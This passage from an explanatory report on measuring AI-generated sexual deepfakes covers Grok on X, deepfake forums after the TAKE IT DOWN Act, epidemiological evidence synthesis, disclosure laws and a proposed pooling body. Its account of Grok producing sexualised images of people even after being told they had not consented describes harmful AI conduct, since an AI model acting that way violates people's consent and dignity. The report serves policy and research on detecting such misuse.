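Conger and colleagues write that the first restriction significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't say by how much. Fontana and colleagues' later data can't be used to estimate the reduction either, because their accounts collected about the same number of conversations regardless of how heavily Grok was used.

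The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January. AI Forensics took this as a sign of new safeguards, which is plausible, but the first restriction also changed who was making the images. Verified users made 22% of them before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards.

This change alone could produce the fall. Suppose that 10% of verified users' images had shown minimal attire all along, and 61% of everyone else's:

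0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 61% = 50%

If the share among verified users was already 10%, shutting out everyone else would bring the overall share down to 10% without any new filter. But verified users may well have behaved much like the others, in which case safeguards caused most of the fall. AI Forensics could check by splitting its December sample by type of account. The share had also already fallen by the time X announced its second restriction, which complicates any simple explanation. X may have switched on the filter before announcing it, or the craze may have been fading.

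The number of sexualised images depends on both total output and the share that is sexualised. If Grok's output fell from 489,000 images a day to 100,000 (an invented figure) and the sexualised share fell from 50% to 10%, the number of sexualised images fell by 96%. If output did not change, the number fell by 80%.

### Three forums after a vote in Congress

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the US law against sharing intimate images without consent. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and a week later one of the best-known forums for sexual deepfakes shut down. The researchers treated the two events as one because their data can't separate them.

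They tracked weekly posts on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. For each category of fake sexual images, they built a "synthetic control" instead of extending a straight line. This control is a weighted average of other pornographic categories on the same forum, with weights chosen to match the fake-image category as closely as possible before the vote. Any gap between the two series after the vote is the estimated effect.

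To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis on each of the other categories as if the law had targeted it. They then ranked all the categories by how far each departed from its synthetic control. The ranks below are for the category the law actually targeted.

| Forum and category | Average gap, posts a week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 |
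| Forum B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Forum B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Forum B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| Anonymous imageboard, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

A given category would rank first out of 27 by chance about 4% of the time. The imageboard had only ten categories to compare, so the chance there was 10%. It had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote. The researchers read 1,000 posts that opened threads in its requests section, and 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone. Many of the targets were wives, classmates or colleagues.

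On Forum A, the number of posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a British online-safety deadline on 16 March. Moving the start date back to that deadline gave a similar gap of 763 posts a week.

The gap may have a simpler explanation. AI image tools were improving and spreading, which would increase posts of AI-made images much more than posts in ordinary pornographic categories. The synthetic control would miss this acceleration, so the gap would look like an effect of the law. Activity might even have grown faster without the vote.

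The study therefore gives good evidence that these forums saw no visible collapse, but weaker evidence that the vote and the shutdown caused the increases. It also provides little evidence about the effect of the law's takedown rules, since platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal process. Forum A appears to ignore removal requests anyway.

### Displacement

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms. Such displacement has happened before. The deepfake forum that closed in 2025 had opened a week after Reddit banned a similar community. After US laws against online sex trafficking passed in 2018, two large sex-advertising sites closed, and within months advertisements and visits had increased on sites outside US jurisdiction.

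But people leaving the closed forum can't easily account for the growth on Forum A. According to the study, the closed forum had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Forum A's gap alone is more than five times that. Forum A also gained 111 extra newly active contributors a week, or about 2,550 over the 23 weeks after the vote, whereas only 1,880 people had ever contributed to the closed forum. Some of the 2,550 may be the same people returning after a break of two months or more. Still, most of the growth must have come from elsewhere, unless the closed forum was far busier at the end or many of its silent readers started posting.

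After X's restrictions, Grok's own website and app were the obvious place for users to go. AI Forensics was still finding sexualised images there on 19 January, many of them far more explicit than those on X. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot, which sometimes produced such images even after they said the subject did not consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a later investigation by Wired with similar findings. These reports show that users could move to the website and app, but not how many did.

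To measure displacement, researchers need counts from the alternative services before and after the restriction. If the restriction reduces abusive images on X by 200,000 a day and increases them elsewhere by 50,000, a quarter of the activity has moved and the net fall is 150,000. Researchers who see only half of the activity elsewhere would find a rise of only 25,000 and overstate the net fall. xAI could compare accounts on its two services, but nobody outside the company can.

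### Google Flu Trends

When direct counts are slow, researchers sometimes use a faster signal that usually rises and falls with cases. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu activity from Google searches. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with the CDC's records of doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. Flu Trends estimates were available about a day later, while the CDC's took a week or two.

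The system badly underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009. After an update, it began to overestimate flu, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate of flu-related doctor visits was more than twice the CDC's. In 2014, the political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues reported that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

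Lazer's team thought that some of the chosen search terms had followed the winter season rather than flu. Google had also started suggesting related searches, which probably led people to make more flu searches even when no more of them were ill. Projecting forward the CDC's figures from a few weeks earlier gave better estimates than the search data alone, and combining the two worked better still.

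On X, a count of requests containing the word "bikini" could have misled in the same way, by falling even if misuse did not. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In Fontana and colleagues' data from February and March, only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a change into swimwear. Suppose the share was 40% in early January, and an analyst multiplied the number of bikini requests by 2.5 to estimate all cases. By March, the same calculation would have given only about 13% of the true number. To catch the shift, the analyst would have to read a random sample of all image requests every month and recalculate the multiplier from it.

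## Combining the signals and running a standing system

A regulator who uses several of these methods will usually get different answers. Epidemiologists combine such answers through evidence synthesis. They write an equation linking each source to the hidden number, give every uncertain quantity a range, and calculate which values fit all the sources together. The usual framework is Bayesian. As *An evidence synthesis approach to estimating the incidence of seasonal influenza* explains, the analyst starts with a range for each quantity (the prior) and uses the data to produce an updated range (the posterior).

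### How England estimates undiagnosed HIV

Clinics can't count people who have HIV and don't know it. Presanis, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in undiagnosed HIV prevalence in England*, estimated their number by dividing the population into groups, such as men in London aged 35 to 44 who have sex with men. For each group,

undiagnosed infections = population × share in the group × HIV prevalence × (1 − share diagnosed)

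The census and a national survey of sexual behaviour give the sizes of most groups. Sexual health clinics supply data on infections among their attendees. A national register shows how many people have a diagnosis, which has to equal population × share in the group × prevalence × share diagnosed. The sources therefore constrain each other. If the survey suggests that a group is larger than expected, its prevalence or share diagnosed must be lower for the total to match the register.

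The researchers used some biased sources in limited ways. A survey at gay venues in London probably reaches men at higher risk than average, so they used it only to compare men who attend clinics with men who don't. They treated a capture-recapture estimate of the number of people who inject drugs as a minimum, and assumed the true number was one to four times as large.

The estimated number of undiagnosed infections fell from 11,600 in 2013 (range 8,300 to 17,700) to 5,900 in 2019 (4,400 to 8,700).

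### A worked example for fake nudes

Suppose a regulator wants to know how many people in one country appeared in AI-made fake nudes last year. All the figures here are invented. "Within a factor of 3" means the 95% range runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

| Source | Estimate | Within a factor of | 95% range | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of victims | 40,000 | 3 | 13,000 to 120,000 | 33% |
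| Web traffic | 15,000 | 4 | 3,800 to 60,000 | 20% |
| Reports, corrected for ascertainment | 25,000 | 2.5 | 10,000 to 63,000 | 47% |

All the estimates have to measure the same quantity, the number of people depicted. The traffic estimate is 10,000 people who uploaded photographs (within a factor of 3) multiplied by an assumed 1.5 new victims in the country per uploader (within a factor of 2.3). The combined uncertainty is a factor of about 4, rather than the 6.9 that comes from multiplying the two factors, because independent errors are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction. The reports estimate is the 2,500 people reported to hotlines divided by an ascertainment (the share of victims who are reported) of 10%, which could be anywhere from 4% to 25%.

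Because these errors multiply, the regulator should average the logarithms of the estimates and give more weight to the more precise ones:

weight = 1 / (ln factor)²

The weights are 0.83, 0.52 and 1.19, which add up to 2.54. The weighted average of the logarithms is 10.18, and e^10.18 is about 26,000. The factor for the combined estimate is e^(1/√2.54), or 1.87, so the range is 14,000 to 49,000.

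The calculation also narrows the estimate of ascertainment. If 14,000 to 49,000 people were depicted and 2,500 of them were reported, ascertainment was between 5% and 18%, compared with the 4% to 25% that the regulator started with.

### Why the range is too narrow

The formula assumes the three errors are independent. But the regulator may well have taken the 10% ascertainment from the survey, by asking victims whether they had contacted a hotline. Suppose half of the people who said they were victims were not, and none of those had contacted a hotline. The survey estimate should then be 20,000. Ascertainment among the real victims is 20%, so the estimate from reports falls to 12,500. The combined estimate drops to about 15,000, close to the bottom of the published range, because a single error in the questionnaire affected both estimates.

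If the regulator can't trace the shared errors, it can assume a correlation between each pair of errors. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same weights, the range widens to about 11,000 to 63,000.

No correlation can account for cases that all three sources miss, such as pictures that someone makes on a private computer and never shares. The regulator should state that the estimate leaves these cases out.

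### When the sources disagree

*The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009) gives two very different estimates of the share of people with swine flu symptoms who died.

The researchers first estimated how many people moved from each level of the surveillance pyramid to the next. About 51.5% of people with symptoms saw a doctor, 2.9% of those went into hospital, and 2.7% of hospital patients died. Multiplying these rates implies that 0.04% of people with symptoms died in hospital, and deaths outside hospital add about 0.01 percentage points. Each step allowed for missed cases. For example, the researchers assumed that testing and reporting had picked up between 20% and 35% of the patients who saw a doctor. The full model estimated that 0.048% of people with symptoms died, with a range of 0.026% to 0.096%.

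For the other estimate, they divided deaths in New York City by the number of residents who had flu-like illness according to a telephone survey. This gave 0.007%, with a range of 0.005% to 0.009%. The two ranges don't overlap. If a tenth of Americans fell ill, the first range implied 7,800 to 29,000 deaths and the second 1,500 to 2,700.

The researchers looked for the reason the two estimates differed rather than averaging them, which would have hidden the problem. About 12% of people in the telephone survey had reported flu-like illness, but 18.5% and 20.8% had done so in two 2003 surveys, taken when the city had no known flu outbreak. Many of the 12% therefore probably had something else, which would make the second estimate too low. The researchers treated it as a lower bound and concluded that the true value probably lies between the two estimates. A survey about fake nudes can go wrong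 in the same way if people wrongly say they are victims.

There are formal tests for such conflicts. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) describes one that splits the evidence into two groups, estimates the same quantity from each, and calculates how plausible it is that the true difference is zero. In a model that used twelve sources to study HIV among pregnant women in Britain, the test flagged two, both about women who inject drugs. In a model of flu in England, it found conflict for children but not for adults. There were so few adult blood samples that almost any number would have been compatible with them, so passing the test doesn't always mean that the sources agree.

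In the fake-nudes illustration, the survey estimate is 2.7 times the traffic estimate. Given the uncertainty in both, a ratio of up to 5.9 could easily be chance, so there is no sign of conflict. If the survey had given 200,000, the ratio would be 13. The weighting formula would still produce a combined estimate of 44,000, with a range of 24,000 to 83,000 that contains neither original estimate. In that case, the regulator should publish the two estimates separately and find out why they differ. If many respondents gave false answers, the survey needs fixing. If most of the images came from apps or private models, shutting down websites would achieve little.

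Analysts can also make sources agree by adding a bias term to the model. Rosinska, Gwiazda and colleagues did this for unrepresentative Polish data in *Bayesian evidence synthesis to estimate HIV prevalence* (2015). *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) points out that the Polish study had not formally measured the conflict between its sources, and tests for it directly. It is better to test for conflict before adding bias terms, because a flexible enough term can remove almost any disagreement.

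### Judging a standing system

A single estimate soon goes out of date, so a regulator who wants to track misuse needs a system that collects data continuously. The CDC guidelines' criteria for judging such a system can be adapted as follows.

| Criterion | What to ask about a misuse system |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | What share of cases does it record, and would it notice a surge? |
| Predictive value | What share of recorded cases are real? |
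| Timeliness | How long does it take for a case to reach someone who can act? |
| Representativeness | Which services, languages and kinds of victim are missing? |
| Stability | Does it publish on schedule, and could it continue if one company stopped sending data? |
| Cost | How much staff time and money does each additional case take? |

The CDC gives examples of how to measure these. Health officials typically learned of a *Shigella* infection 11 days after symptoms began, which was too late because the patient could already have infected others. In Kentucky in 1983, an active search for hepatitis A cost $4,299. It found nine more cases than passive reporting and prevented an estimated seven infections, at a cost of about $600 each. A regulator could calculate the same figure for a team that searches for fake nudes and gets them removed.

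The criteria conflict, because a more sensitive system also raises more false alarms. False alarms are acceptable in an early-warning system but not in an estimate used to set a budget, although that estimate can arrive months later. It therefore makes sense to run a fast part, such as a weekly check of a few fixed sites, and a slow part, such as a yearly survey combined with random samples from company logs.

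The yearly survey should keep its main questions unchanged and leave room for new ones. The CDC's telephone survey of health behaviour, for example, has common questions and lets each state add others. In 2007 it included questions about flu-like illness in nine states. When swine flu appeared in 2009, researchers could ask the same questions in the same states and compare the answers.

The guidelines also stress acceptability, the willingness of people and organisations to take part. An easy sign of low acceptability is a large share of fields left blank or marked "unknown", as in the CyberTipline's AI-linked reports.

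### What every issue should publish

A company or agency can't publish everything, but readers need at least the case definition, the denominator, the detector's errors and any changes since the last issue. Here is an invented entry for one provider and one quarter:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case definition | A user asks for a nude or sexualised picture of a real adult who has not agreed to it, and the model produces one |
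| Denominator | 1 million users drawn at random from all accounts active from July to September, including business customers |
| Detector error | Reviewers confirmed 400 of 600 flagged users; in a separate test, the detector caught 80 of 100 known cases |
| Estimate | 500 per million users (range 440 to 580) |
| Changes since the last issue | Swimwear now counts; without it, the estimate would be 400, compared with 380 last quarter |

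Without the last row, readers would think misuse had risen by 32%. Under the old definition it rose by 5%, which could be due to chance. The entry takes up less than a page and reveals nothing about how the detector works.

### What the law obliges companies to disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on their content moderation using standard templates. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA. Anthropic says the templates are "not always suitable" for this kind of service. They were designed mainly for services where people post content that others can see, and they count the company's moderation actions. Like ban totals, these counts are weak evidence of how common misuse is.

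The DSA also gives researchers a right to data, but only from very large platforms and search engines. Researchers who meet certain conditions can request data that is already public on a platform. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through national regulators for internal data, which could include a platform's own detection results.

These rights don't always work in practice. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, wanted to build a detector for the promotion of nudify tools on large platforms. According to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, it asked X for public data in June 2025. X refused, saying the application had not shown a connection to the systemic risks listed in the DSA, the same wording it had used to reject many other requests. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later wrote to individual staff, but got no answer. Apple and Google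 gave access to app-store data fairly easily. Meta also gave access, but under rules that made it harder to report abusive content.

This is one side's account, but X also refused the Delft researchers who studied Grok. At the end of 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. Marsh considers this a hesitant response to long-running violations. The delay alone is a serious problem for a standing system, since AlgorithmWatch had applied six months before the Grok surge and still had no data when it happened.

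Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and the European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template. The duty was due to apply from August 2026. In July, however, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before those dates.

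Even after that, it will miss most of the misuse discussed here. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that scores exams or sorts job applications among its high-risk examples, but not general image generators. The ban on nudification tools has applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), but it doesn't require anyone to count how often such tools are used.

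Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

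California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and effective from January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These are extreme events, such as the theft of a model that leads to injury, or a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Even ten thousand fake nudes of pupils would fall far below that threshold. The law as enacted provides for yearly anonymised summaries from 2027.

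None of these laws obliges a company to publish what share of its users misuse its models.

### Should an independent body pool the data?

A parliament could set up a body that collects figures from all the large AI companies and publishes them on a fixed date. Using one case definition would make the figures comparable, and no company could withhold a quarter's figures because they were embarrassing. The body could also avoid double-counting people who misuse more than one company's models. Anthropic argues that understanding AI's effects on society is too big a job for AI companies alone.

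Disease surveillance already uses very sensitive records, and most people would want their chatbot history treated at least as carefully. The HIV estimates by Presanis and colleagues use data that every publicly commissioned sexual health service in England sends to the national health agency, with codes in place of names.

Privacy is the most obvious objection. A central store of conversations would attract hackers, and the CDC warns that removing names may not protect people when there are only a few cases. The body could avoid most of this risk by collecting only counts, which companies can combine through secure aggregation.

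The effort required is a weaker objection, at least for simple counts. Anthropic found its pilot with outside researchers slow and demanding, and said that repeated privacy reviews would have made the studies infeasible. But those researchers asked new, open-ended questions. A quarterly count in the same five categories needs one thorough privacy review and lighter ones after that.

Companies would have reason to weaken their detectors to lower their reported rates, especially if a high rate led to fines. The body would therefore have to test the detectors itself. Outside organisations already test medical laboratories by sending them samples and checking their results. The body could similarly send each company invented examples of misuse, mixed with harmless conversations, and correct the company's count for the cases its detector missed.

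Mission creep is harder to prevent. Once a body can follow one person across several companies, the police will want to use it, and a later government could add new categories of misuse, such as criticism of officials. Research findings already reach enforcement teams. When Anthropic's research tool finds violations, for example, the company shares the aggregated results with its safeguards staff. That is reasonable for a company enforcing its own rules, but a national body would have far more data and would answer to a government.

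The safest design gives the body no way to identify anyone. England's HIV survey of people who inject drugs keeps test results unlinked from names. The equivalent here would be a body that receives totals, uses categories fixed by law, and never holds account details. It would have to rely on encrypted matching to avoid counting the same person twice. It also could not warn a company about a dangerous user, which is a loss, but companies and the police can investigate individuals without its help.

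Such a body would still receive data only from companies that comply, so it would also need funding for a yearly victim survey. If the companies' misuse counts fell while the survey figure rose, the body should investigate whether misuse had moved to where those companies can't detect it.
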